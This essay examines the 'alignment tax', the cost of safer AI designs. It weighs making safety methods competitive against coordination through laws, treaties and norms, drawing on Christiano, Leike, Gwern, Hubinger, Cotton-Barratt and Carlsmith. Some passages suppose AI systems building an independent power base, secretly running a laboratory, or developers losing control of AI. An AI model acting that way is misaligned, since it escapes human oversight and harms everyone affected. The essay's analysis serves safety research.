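# Must AI safety techniques be competitive, or can coordination absorb their cost?

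## The cost of safer AI and two ways to deal with it

AI safety is the field that aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. One recurring proposal is to build systems that do less on their own, which usually sacrifices some other benefit. A taxi company faces a similar tradeoff on a small scale when it decides between self-driving cars, which choose a route and drive it, and a navigation app for its drivers, which predicts the fastest route and leaves the driving to a person.

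The company that picks the app keeps a driver who can ignore a bad instruction. But it must pay the driver, park the car when the shift ends, and grow only as fast as it can hire. If a rival runs driverless cars and passengers do not mind, the rival can charge less and answer more calls. The cautious company can try to close that gap, or it can press the city to require a driver in every taxi, so that the rival has to pay the same wages. Researchers who favour safer but weaker AI have the same two options, and they disagree about which one to count on.

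### The safety tax

Researchers call this kind of gap a safety tax, or an alignment tax (alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend). *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry by markovial and other users of the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment, defines the tax as the extra money, staff time and computing power needed to build an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, plus any loss in performance. markovial concedes that the word "tax" is a little misleading, because much of what it covers isn't money.

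A system's safety tax is always measured against the best unsafe system the developer could have built. A navigation app is much better than a paper map, but its safety tax depends on how it compares with the self-driving car the taxi company could have had instead.

At one extreme there is no tax. The safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. At the other extreme, making the system safe destroys all of its performance, so people must choose between an unsafe system and no benefit from AI at all. markovial expects the truth to lie somewhere between, which is surely right but leaves a wide range. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, an essay from 2022, points out that developers learn the real size of the tax only in retrospect, once they have found all their mistakes. Even then, a system that has not failed yet may just have been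 lucky. People are therefore debating whether the world can bear the tax before anyone knows how large it is.

The idea is older than its name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) that an aligned system needs extra code and testing, and that its builders cannot do everything the fastest way. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) As a working figure, he proposed that a careful project would take at least 50 percent or two years longer, whichever is less, than one that cut every corner. He based this on analogies with rockets, space probes and hospital equipment, so it is only an experienced guess.

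The earliest use of *alignment tax* that Wiktionary records is in a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano, who credited the notion to Yudkowsky, used the term to mean the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is as competent as possible.

### Reducing the tax or getting it paid

Christiano also distinguished two ways to deal with the tax, and this distinction is central to the dispute. One is to reduce the tax so that a developer would choose the safe version anyway, and the other is to get somebody to bear it.

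Researchers can reduce the alignment tax in two ways. They can find ways to align the algorithms that are already widely used, or they can advance other algorithms that are easier to align. In the 2019 talk, Christiano illustrated the second approach by contrasting a system whose beliefs people can inspect with an opaque one that engineers have optimised until it works. Anyone who thinks the inspectable kind is easier to align can lower the tax by making it more capable. Much work on AI that does not act on its own takes this approach, with researchers hoping to build an adviser so good that people lose little by giving up the agent.

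The Effective Altruism Forum's entry, *Alignment tax*, distinguishes persuading individual developers to accept the tax from arranging for a whole group to accept it together. A company whose nearest rival is many months behind may be able to bear a large tax alone, but a company without such a lead falls behind if it does so.

Suppose the tax is T and the largest tax developers will accept is W. Developers use the safe design when T is no greater than W. Research lowers T, while persuasion and coordination raise W. For example, if a safe design performs 40 percent worse than its rival and developers will accept a tax of only 10 percent, they won't use it. Research that halves the tax to 20 percent would not change that by itself, and neither would a law that raises W to 20 percent, but the two together would be just enough. W varies among developers. If a single unsafe system could do catastrophic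 damage, the W that matters is that of the least willing developer able to build one.

T also changes. *Safety tax functions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this tax as varying with how powerful a technology has become. Some problems have a clean solution. Once engineers had error-correcting codes, for example, they could deal with noisy signals at trivial cost. Others, such as computer security, are a continuing expense because every advance in the underlying systems opens new lines of attack. Most technologies probably mix the two, so the tax peaks while the hard problems are unsolved and then falls to a lower, permanent level. If AI follows that pattern, an arrangement for sharing the cost has to last through the peak. That is much easier for governments than bearing the peak rate forever, but still difficult if the peak comes when the systems are most valuable.

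### Agents and non-agentic AI

An agent is an AI system that pursues goals by choosing and carrying out actions over many steps. Non-agentic AI predicts, explains or answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. As the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky described the difference, both kinds of system first calculate which action would score best by some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a non-agentic system, or "tool", shows it to a person, along with the alternatives and their likely results, and the person decides whether to use it.

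The simplest non-agentic design is a question-answerer, often called an oracle. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that its operators can isolate it from the world fairly easily, and that they can check some answers with little effort even when finding them was very hard. A second design is a predictor, which might sort chemical structures into likely and unlikely drugs before doctors run the actual trials. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", which is meant to explain and forecast without having goals, is of this kind. A third is a set of narrow services, like those the engineer Eric Drexler has described, in which one system translates, another designs circuits, another checks proofs, and none runs the whole operation.

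People who fear advanced AI mostly fear a system that outthinks its makers and takes irreversible actions, so a system that takes no actions looks much less alarming. But a buyer who accepts the tax on such a design may get less safety than promised. People check an adviser less as they come to trust it, and a summary can leave out a crucial drawback. Language models trained only to predict text also turned out to imitate agents quite well. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the best-known argument against tool AI, describes all three difficulties.

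### Why non-agentic designs carry a tax

The independent writer Gwern Branwen's main argument is that people who use AI tools, which only advise, will lose to competitors who use agents, which act. On this view, agents are worth more because people want things done, and having a person approve every step slows the work. Agents will also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run learns more from the same resources. And since an agent can always confine itself to giving advice, the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

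The argument about approval is the strongest. If human approval takes half the time a trading firm needs for each decision, better software can never make the firm more than twice as fast. The share of time spent on approval also grows as the software improves. If a system needs nine minutes for a decision and a supervisor needs one, removing the supervisor saves a tenth of the time. Once a better system needs only one minute, removing the supervisor saves half. A design that seems competitive this year can therefore become too slow to compete as software improves, even if the design stays the same.

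Gwern uses chess as an example of humans becoming a liability. In "advanced chess", where players may consult a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among the machine's suggestions. From about 2007, wins increasingly came from human errors, even clicking on the wrong square. This history is telling, but chess is about as favourable a case for automation as one could find, because the rules are fixed, the score is clear, and a bad move can at worst lose a game.

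The argument about intelligence shows that an agent need not be worse than a tool, since it can always restrict itself to advice. Even this assumes, as Gwern grants, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. The argument does not show how much better an agent will be, which anyone estimating a tax needs to know. Many of the "actions" in the argument are also internal, such as concentrating on one part of an input or selecting examples to train on. A system could do those things without ever sending an email or placing an order. There is a lot of room between pure advice and full autonomy. Automated trading programs, for example, act without a person's approval but within tight limits on what they may do.

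Still, developers have behaved much as Gwern predicted. They are making their systems more agentic because customers want it and it makes business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Gwern's argument doesn't rule out a political answer, however. Gwern allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but insists that the pressure to adopt them will never go away.

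### What coordination can take the form of

Coordination is any arrangement that makes rivals bear a cost together. The simplest form is a law, such as a city's requirement that every taxi have a driver. A law applies only within a country's borders, so countries that fear competition from each other's industries would need a treaty. Companies can also reach an agreement among themselves, with or without government encouragement, and a profession can develop a norm that its members follow because colleagues would think badly of anyone who did not.

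Norms are the easiest of these to start and to abandon. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. A commenter on *AI alignment landscape*, the post in which Christiano shared the slides of his talk, saw this as a sign that researchers could coordinate on when not to release a model. The commenter also read the policy half of Christiano's scheme as partly an effort to improve society's ability to bear the technical tax. GPT-2 was a modest test of that ability, and OpenAI published the full model before the end of the year.

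These arrangements remove the disadvantage of bearing the tax when rivals do not, but they don't make the tax smaller, and customers still get a slower or more expensive product. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a company without competitors has a motive to skip a safety method that weakens or delays its model, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and every day of delay loses sales. A rule that binds all rivals equally therefore still needs someone to enforce it.

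### The two positions

The strong version of the first position is that developers will adopt a safety method only if its tax is close to zero. A method with a higher tax will go unused while somebody less careful deploys the agent, so the work on it will have done little good. *AGI isn't just a technology*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, leans this way. It endorses Gwern's argument and dismisses as implausible the hope that humanity will collectively stop short of fully agentic AI. In the moderate version, society can accept some tax, but every increase makes agreement harder, so researchers should aim for competitive methods (those with almost no tax) and settle for less only when they must. Christiano argues for competitiveness in this moderate form.

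The strong version of the opposing position is that governments can and should restrict agents outright, through domestic laws and international treaties, so that safer designs never have to compete with them. The moderate version is that rules and norms can offset a limited competitive disadvantage, perhaps only for the most dangerous uses or only until research has reduced it, and that this is enough to make a less competitive design worth having ready.

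Many researchers hold some mixture of the two views. Leike wants the tax to be as low as possible, but his warning that companies in a competitive market cannot bear a significant tax applies only if nobody enforces universal standards. Someone more hopeful about enforcement could accept this warning and conclude that safety techniques don't need to be competitive.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* shows how much the forecast matters. It starts from the premise that agents are dangerous, while large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, are useful and largely harmless when used as tools. The natural response is to restrict agents and promote tools. But if people are going to build agents regardless, the essay suggests that it might be better to speed up agents and hold back tools, because widespread, excellent planning tools would give the first serious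 agents far more power.

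## What counts as a cost, and when a cost is too large

A safer system can cost more in several ways, and one kind of cost may ruin a developer that could easily bear another. For example, a rich taxi company can pay its drivers for years, but money won't help much on a night when no driver wants to work.

### Lost performance, extra work and delay

Leike divides the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is the ability an aligned system loses compared with an unaligned one. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning the system, including wages for the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a trained but unaligned model into one fit to release.

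*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* measures lost performance in computing power, or "compute". If an aligned model does worse at a task, its developer can often recover the loss by letting the model compute for longer, and the tax is the extra compute this takes. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one needs twice the compute, which is a tax of 100 percent. Leike puts the tax at 40 percent for a model that writes four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but only three of those answers are extra, so 30 percent would be more consistent.

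A developer pays most development costs once, however large the model. Leike's rough guess was that aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. He thought aligning a model ten times larger would have taken about the same effort. Alignment took OpenAI about nine months the first time and about three months later on, because the team could reuse code and data. But Leike warned that these savings won't last, since more capable models will eventually need different techniques.

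These categories fit some designs better than others. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger assessed a non-agentic design called "microscope AI". Developers train a network only to predict, then use transparency tools (software for inspecting what a network has learned) to extract its knowledge. People study that knowledge and make the decisions themselves.

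The development tax on microscope AI is mainly the cost of building tools good enough to interpret a large network. It also includes a delay, because a trained network is of little use until somebody understands what it has learned. The performance tax is harder to state. Leike's conversion doesn't work here, because no amount of extra compute makes up for the fact that the system never acts.

### Competitive to train and competitive to use

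Hubinger's own division suits this problem better. A design is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could build it without losing all of that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Leike's development and delay taxes mostly affect training competitiveness, and his performance tax affects performance competitiveness.

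Microscope AI does fairly well on training. Developers were already good at training powerful predictors in 2020, and Hubinger expected that to continue, although he left open how expensive it would be to extract what the predictors had learned. He was less sure about performance. Microscope AI is unlikely to control a robot's fingers, and it doesn't help with decisions that are too small and numerous to pay a person to make. But if people mainly want AI for a few important decisions, such as a chief executive's, then keeping a person involved is cheap and better knowledge might be enough.

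A design can therefore be competitive for one purpose and useless for another. Hubinger's second non-agentic example, "STEM AI", learns only science, engineering and mathematics. It might be worth more than any other kind of AI if it cured major diseases. But it is safe only if it never models people, so developers couldn't use it to work out how to align later systems with human wishes.

Whether a cost is too large also depends on the kind of competition. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes performance, cost and date competitiveness, and imagines futures in which different ones decide the outcome. If the first sufficiently capable system improves itself so fast that its owners gain control of everything, a rival system that arrives 100 days later loses even if it is twice as capable and half the price. If AI agents instead take over the economy gradually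 over decades, price and performance decide the outcome and a late start hardly matters. In a long political struggle between powerful factions, the faction with the most capable AI advisers might win, even if those advisers are expensive. Non-agentic AI is most competitive in this last future, because the factions need AI for advice. Kokotajlo meant these futures as illustrations, not forecasts.

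Leike points out that an AI system doing alignment research doesn't have to compete for customers. Suppose the research needed for each new model would cost 1 percent of the model's development budget. A tax of 1,000 percent on the research system would raise that to 11 percent, which a developer might well accept. Leike thought that even a 10-fold or 100-fold performance tax could be tolerable here, although delay would still matter if other AI work continued. Non-agentic research assistants could therefore be worth running even if they were far too expensive to sell.

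### Shares that shrink, hold steady or grow

Christiano would count an alignment method as competitive if the share of resources spent on alignment research and extra running costs falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful.

The difference between this and a fixed percentage is small at first but becomes very large as the project grows. In the following example, three methods each cost $10 million on a $100 million project. The first method's cost grows with the square root of the project's size, the second's in proportion to it, and the third's somewhat faster than the project.

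| Spending on capability | Shrinking share | Fixed share | Growing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million (10%) | $10 million (10%) | $10 million (10%) |
| $10 billion | $100 million (1%) | $1 billion (10%) | $3.2 billion (32%) |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion (0.1%) | $100 billion (10%) | $1 trillion (100%) |

Reusable code and data take up a shrinking share of the total cost for as long as the technique keeps working. Writing every answer twice takes up a fixed share, so it fails Christiano's test. Human approval of every step takes up a growing share, as the example of the supervisor showed. The share for microscope AI will probably grow if people have to read each network by hand, but good automatic tools might hold it steady or shrink it.

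A permanent tax of 2 percent fails the test, though many developers would barely notice it. A method whose tax starts at 300 percent and halves with each generation of models passes, though perhaps nobody would use it for the first few generations. Christiano holds the moderate position, so the test is better read as a target for researchers than as a prediction of what developers will refuse.

### The tax as a curve

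Owen Cotton-Barratt draws the varying tax of his essay *Safety tax functions* as a curve. For every level of capability, the curve shows how much investment in safety would avert the danger. Capability and safety can both be measured by what they cost, in dollars or researcher-months, so dividing one by the other gives the required tax at that level:

required tax = S(C) / C

A one-off solution and a permanent levy are both special cases. Suppose a problem has a solution that costs $600 million to find and almost nothing to apply. Once researchers find it, S stays at $600 million while C keeps growing, so the tax is 6 percent of a $10 billion investment in capability, 0.6 percent of $100 billion, and eventually close to nothing. With a permanent levy of 2 percent, S is always 0.02 × C and the curve is flat. If the technology needs both, the tax is 8 percent at $10 billion and 2.6 percent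 at $100 billion, and it approaches 2 percent as C grows.

The curve usually also starts low, because a weak technology needs little protection, so the peak comes somewhere in the middle. Cotton-Barratt says there could be several peaks, or none if researchers finish the safety work early.

He considers four features of the curve, and guesses that they matter in this order:

1. **The height of the peak.** If the tax never exceeds 0.1 percent, coordination should be fairly easy. If safety ever needs 1,000 times as much investment as capability, it will have to be extraordinary.
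2. **How suddenly the peak comes.** A jump in capability can leave a developer needing to put almost all new work into safety for a while. If a project has spent $1 billion on capability and $10 million on safety, and a breakthrough raises the required tax from 1 to 50 percent, it is suddenly $490 million short.
3. **How long the peak lasts.** People may be more willing to make a large effort if they expect it to end.
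4. **Where the curve settles.** Competition has unlimited time to wear down a permanent levy, so even a modest one matters.

Christiano's test is about the fourth feature, the level at which the cost finally settles, which Cotton-Barratt ranks last. A method whose cost settles at zero could still fail because the cost peaked too high, while one with a small permanent cost might succeed. The peak seems the more urgent concern for anyone choosing between research projects, because a low final cost is worth little if nobody survives until then.

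Safety is a matter of degree, so Cotton-Barratt also draws a family of curves, one for each level of risk that people might tolerate. The curves lie close together when engineers understand a danger well, and a little more spending then buys a lot of safety. If the danger is poorly understood, as may be true of AI, the curves are far apart, and a "10 percent tax" means little unless we also know how much risk would remain after paying it.

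In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) expects the safety tax for AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning. Systems about as smart as people would struggle to build an independent base of power or secretly run a leading laboratory. By the time AI is vastly smarter, he thinks researchers and their AI systems will have worked out much of the theory of supervising it. In between, AI might automate capability research faster than safety research, partly because capability progress is easier to score, and this would raise the tax just as the stakes are rising.

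If AI automated safety research first, the tax would fall. AI might also make treaties and other agreements easier to reach. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in his picture. The later decline in the tax depends on AI systems being good at judging which directions are safe. Will Aldred, replying to the essay, gave only a 30 or 40 percent chance that superintelligence would by default be good enough at philosophy to avoid a catastrophe.

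### Turning overhead into months

Since developers' computing power keeps growing, a developer who needs more of it can wait. That makes it possible to convert an overhead into a delay. Suppose a safe design needs f times as much training compute as the best unsafe design to reach the same capability, and that each developer's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year. (Effective compute is the amount of training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data.) After t years, effective compute has grown by a factor of g^t, so the safe developer reaches its rival's present level when g^t = f. Solving for t and converting to months gives:

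months behind = 12 × ln(f) / ln(g)

*Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The usual estimate for algorithmic progress is about threefold a year. It comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. Multiplying the two rates gives a g of about 15. A threefold overhead is then equivalent to a delay of 4.9 months, and a tenfold overhead to a delay of 10.2 months.

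The threefold figure may be too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year once post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful product) is included. He gives an 80 percent chance that the truth lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. With compute still growing fivefold a year, the delays in months are:

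| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Growth in effective compute (g) | 2-fold overhead | 3-fold overhead | 10-fold overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 12.0 |
| 3-fold | 15 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 10.2 |
| 10-fold | 50 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| 50-fold | 250 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 5.0 |

When the field moves faster, a given overhead causes a shorter delay. But each month of delay then leaves a developer further behind in capability, so the shorter delay is less reassuring than it seems.

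How much delay a developer can bear depends on its lead. Epoch AI combines many tests into a capabilities index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. At the usual pace, a two-point lead equals about 1.7 months. Using the formula to convert that delay into an overhead, OpenAI could have accepted roughly 50 percent if g is 15, or 75 percent if g is 50, before Anthropic caught up. These figures may be too high, because the margins of error that Epoch AI reports for the top models are wider than the two-point gap.

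Other developers are further behind. In July, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored about 154, a level OpenAI had passed seven months earlier. Epoch AI calculates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Conversions from points to months are rough, since the average gap of 8 points would be nearly seven months at the usual pace. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. A threefold overhead would therefore set the leader back to about the level of the best open-weight models, and a tenfold overhead would probably put it behind them.

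Users may notice even smaller differences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of one another in March on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 25-point lead means people prefer the higher-rated model about 54 percent of the time.

The delay formula assumes steady growth, but Ho notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute. If compute stopped growing and software improved threefold a year, a threefold overhead would set a developer back a full year. The formula also assumes that a developer who falls behind keeps the same growth rate, but it might lose customers and then the money for new chips. Finally, the formula assumes that better software helps equally at every scale. In experiments Ho describes, the transformer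 (the network design behind today's language models) was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A developer with less compute to spare might therefore miss part of the gain.

The formula also requires the overhead to stay the same. A fixed overhead leaves the safe developer a constant number of months behind, and a shrinking one lets it catch up. If the overhead doubled every year and g were 15, the developer would fall another three months behind each year. The formula also doesn't apply to costs that extra training can't remove, such as the time a person takes to approve a decision or read a microscope AI's findings.

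Running costs also need separate treatment, because they last as long as the product is on sale. A 10 percent overhead in training delays a model by about 13 days, which hardly anyone would notice, but Leike thought a 10 percent higher price for every answer might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch models easily. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* suggests applying expensive precautions only to the few actions that could be catastrophic. If 0.1 percent of actions cost 100 times as much, the total bill rises by about 10 percent. That is far less than taking the precautions with every action, but it is still the level that worried Leike, and developers would have to recognise the dangerous actions in advance.

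## The argument that safety methods must cost almost nothing

In 2017 Christiano argued that, because of competition, alignment researchers should try to invent safety methods that require people to give up as little as possible, ideally nothing. He pointed out that anyone can avoid building a dangerous AI system by building a spreadsheet instead, but they would give up what the AI system could do.

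### Christiano's four premises

1. If safety makes AI less efficient, the most efficient systems will by default come from whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe.
2. A careful developer or country therefore can't use a costly method alone, because less careful rivals will overtake it.
3. Laws and agreements could make everyone bear the cost, but the higher the cost, the harder they are to arrange. Enforcing such rules within one country is already difficult. Between countries it is harder still, because a country that holds back its own AI industry may fall behind one that doesn't.
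4. Researchers can easily see that a method has a cost, but not how large the cost will be. If they allow themselves methods with "some" cost, they will tend to assume that it is bearable.

Christiano concluded that researchers should look for methods whose share of the total cost shrinks towards zero.

The description of most non-agentic designs is enough to show that they fail this standard. Christiano wanted methods that leave developers free to use any technique, partly because a method that works with every technique we can foresee will probably also work with some that we can't. His example of an uncompetitive method was one that forbids a particular technique. Such a ban obviously puts developers at some disadvantage in general, but it is very hard to say how much. A design that never acts on its own amounts to a ban on agents.

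### What Christiano thought society would pay

People might still adopt a safety method that makes AI systems less efficient. Christiano expected society to be able and willing to sacrifice some efficiency for reliable alignment, and he wanted researchers to make the necessary agreement as easy as possible to reach.

In December 2022, Christiano gave rough estimates in a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company that works on alignment. He expected leading developers to put 5 to 50 percent of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1 to 5 percent. Christiano thought concern about the risks would delay AI by three to six months if they were significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his typical bad scenario. He thought political and institutional obstacles would make a longer delay hard to achieve.

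If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a delay of three to six months is enough to make up for a twofold to fourfold overhead in training, and a year is enough for a 15-fold overhead. A method with a constant threefold overhead fails Christiano's test, yet on his forecast the world might well use it. These were only guesses, though, and developers might spend the delay investigating a warning sign instead of running a method with a higher overhead.

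80,000 Hours' 2018 interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions* partly explains why Christiano nonetheless recommended aiming for almost no cost. He thought the outcome depended more on how people behave, including whether they reach agreements, than on technical research done in advance. But he thought a 10 percent increase in research would be incredibly cheap, while a similarly large change in people's behaviour would be an "epic project".

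This is a good reason for a researcher to do research, but a weaker reason to think that research will be enough. By Christiano's account, only a few papers at each major machine learning conference were then aimed squarely at the problem. Adding 10 percent to the field was easy partly because the field was so small that 10 percent amounted to little research.

### Whether a modest handicap is fatal

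Christiano's premises about competition are strongest when the careful and careless developers are otherwise equal. Suppose a safe method doubles the compute a developer needs. A careful developer with ten times as much compute as its careless rival would still have five times what it needs to match that rival. If the two had equal compute, the same doubling would put the careful developer behind.

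Christiano told 80,000 Hours that early developers would probably build their AI in a world that already contained AI almost as good, which would leave them little room to be picky about how they used their own. OpenAI's narrow lead in September 2026 supports his prediction.

Even in so close a race, a leader with a threefold overhead in training would lose its lead but wouldn't necessarily go out of business. Meta has stayed in the race while months behind OpenAI, but it has an advertising business that pays for its AI. A small company that depends on selling access to its models might not last as long.

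Even if a company survives the handicap of using a safety technique, that handicap could still be a disaster for everyone else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI, warns that if one incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may not achieve much. It makes a similar point about criminals. If one company blocks dangerous requests and another doesn't, a criminal can use the second company's model, however well the first company is doing.

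A safety method that costs nothing would help with most incautious developers, since they would have little reason to refuse it. It wouldn't help with people who want unaligned AI, a group Christiano mentioned in passing, because they could refuse it no matter how little it cost. Others would have to stop them or build safe systems strong enough to defend against theirs.

### Whether a higher cost makes agreement harder

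All else equal, a larger sacrifice gives each party more to gain by cheating. Christiano's extreme case was a world that decides AI shouldn't surpass people at all. That world would forgo enormous benefits, and the arrangement would last only as long as everyone with access to AI held back.

But everything else is rarely equal. People will accept more cost when they are more afraid, which is why Christiano's forecast for alignment spending covered such a wide range. How easily others can detect cheating also matters. Inspectors might find it easier to check whether a company's AI places orders without a person's approval than whether the company has done enough alignment training. A ban on unapproved orders could then be easier to enforce than a training requirement, even if the ban cost far more.

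Christiano said in the interview that he was very uncertain whether developers could agree to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. We can infer from his premise that a higher cost makes agreement harder, but not how high the cost can go before agreement becomes impossible.

An agreement that removed every rival's advantage would also leave some of the pressure to develop AI quickly. Christiano called competition "in some sense, the only reason there's a problem". He meant more than war, because a country that develops technology faster can also claim more of the world's unclaimed resources, and eventually more of space. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, cautious people could ignore the race and take their time. But he estimated that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without any competition, because most people want nicer things next year.

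### Guarding against wishful thinking

Christiano worried that researchers, uncertain about the future, would be too optimistic in judging that a costly method would probably be all right. Requiring methods to cost almost nothing leaves less room for this mistake. The requirement is also crude, because it rejects methods with a trivial permanent cost as well as those with a ruinous one.

Shah and colleagues prefer to measure how much performance is lost by using a safer design. They recommend comparing safer designs with less safe ones on realistic tasks, in conditions as close as possible to actual use, and then working to improve the safer designs' performance. A developer would learn much more from this than from a pass or fail.

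A measurement made today may not hold for later systems. One of the safeguards they discuss is an agent that asks its user before doing anything important. This adds little inconvenience now, because agents make so many mistakes that users need to be consulted anyway. Once agents become reliable, users may prefer to be left alone, and the same safeguard will start to look like a burden. Measuring that burden now would give the false reassurance that Christiano feared.

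AI advisers raise a similar problem. Christiano imagined an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can reject it. If they always reject what they don't understand, they permanently give up many things the AI could have done for them. That loss is small while the AI's reasoning is about as good as ours, so tests on today's systems would hardly show it.

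Researchers who aim for almost no cost can still be too optimistic about how little a method will eventually cost. One commenter told Christiano that aligned systems would always be more complex than unaligned ones, and that the complexity would be costly to design, maintain and secure. Christiano answered that he didn't expect alignment to cost nothing. He hoped that the extra work would grow more slowly than the systems themselves, which is more modest but still optimistic.

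### Methods that are expensive now

Christiano's argument allows for methods that are not yet competitive. He said this was true of the most promising approaches to teaching AI what people want, and he was working on that problem himself.

Iterated amplification, a training method he described in the interview, shows how the cost of human labour might fall. At first a person trains a weak AI. As the AI improves, the person uses several copies of it to help supervise a more capable version. Copies of that version then help supervise the next one. By the end of training the person does very little, so the cost of human labour doesn't have to grow with the AI's abilities. The hope is that each version stays aligned while the team supervising it stays smarter than it is.

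Christiano also suggested that anyone who expects more computing power to solve a problem later should either solve it now or explain how the extra power will help. Automatic tools for interpreting networks give microscope AI at least the beginning of such an explanation, but there is none for human approval of every action. The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to designs that need constant approval than to designs whose extra work is mainly interpretation.

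Researchers can keep improving an expensive method before any company adopts it. If they can explain how it will become cheap, none of Christiano's premises gives them a reason to stop, though the explanation doesn't guarantee that the cost will fall in time.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, lead author of Google DeepMind's plan, had earlier criticised Christiano's whole strategy of setting very demanding requirements. Christiano wanted methods that were competitive, secure against the worst case, and still effective as AI grew more powerful. Researchers would relax these requirements only if they found a fundamental obstacle. Shah thought that the requirements might be unnecessary for a good outcome and that, if meeting them was impossible, researchers might never find out.

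His example was about reliability. Researchers might spend several years looking for a way to be certain that an AI system will never fail catastrophically, when no such way exists and the systems people actually build are reliable enough without it. Similarly, they might spend a decade trying to reduce a tax of 5 percent to zero when developers would happily have accepted it.

Christiano had already given a partial answer. He thought it was very hard to say what is impossible before trying, and that a fundamental obstacle would be worth understanding in detail. That understanding would guide less ambitious research and help society build institutions to cope with whatever alignment couldn't deliver. A proof that safe AI must be much less competitive than unsafe AI would therefore be one of the best arguments for coordination.

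Shah doubted that researchers would get either a solution or a proof. He was pessimistic about finding fundamental obstacles by conceptual reasoning, but he was less confident in this view because such reasoning had occasionally been very important. Christiano was more hopeful. In another exchange, about whether every AI design has an equally capable aligned version, he expected researchers to find either a way to produce that version or a design they could show was impossible to align.

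It is easy to see why some safety methods, such as requiring human approval of every action, are costly. Proving that every possible safety method must be costly is much harder, because the proof would have to cover methods that nobody has invented. Shah's objection is strongest on this point. Eight years after Christiano made his case, Shah and colleagues still described their own approach as a roadmap with many open problems, so anyone waiting for a complete answer would still have been waiting.

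### Carlsmith's lower standard

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects the idea that a solution must provide what he calls "fully competitive safety". This is the ability to safely build ever more powerful AI, up to the most powerful that is physically possible, while keeping up with the most reckless developers, who take almost no precautions.

Carlsmith asks only for "adequately competitive safety", meaning a tax low enough that people don't lose control of AI, given the rivals who actually exist. His earlier notes, also titled *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, give examples of sacrifices he would accept, such as AI that runs 10 percent slower or arrives somewhat later. But he considers a thousandfold slowdown whenever people use the system a very serious drawback, because people might no longer get the main benefits of AI.

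One of Carlsmith's reasons for optimism is that nearly everyone would prefer not to lose control of their own AI. A reckless developer may simply have underestimated the danger, and might become more careful if others gave it better evidence or shared their safety techniques. Christiano more or less takes the reckless rival's attitude as given. Carlsmith grants that there could be exceptions, such as a group that wants to build the most powerful AI possible and doesn't care what the AI does.

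Another reason is that there may be several ways to get most of what people want from superintelligence, by which Carlsmith means AI vastly better than people at almost every mental task. Non-agentic systems are one possibility. They might be slower or more expensive, but he requires only that they deliver roughly the same main benefits.

The overall difference in speed could be small if thinking takes up little of the total time. Suppose a new cancer treatment needs ten years of laboratory work and trials, plus one month of thinking by an agent or ten months by a non-agentic system and its human users. The non-agentic route takes ten times as long to do the thinking but only about 7 percent longer overall. This argument is much less reassuring in a field such as computer hacking, where there may be no step as slow as a clinical trial.

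Carlsmith is especially interested in "transition benefits", his term for safe AI's help in making later AI safe, improving governance and dealing with other urgent risks. If an expensive method produced that help early enough, it wouldn't have to remain competitive forever. He is also willing to give up some benefits, or delay them considerably, if keeping control requires it.

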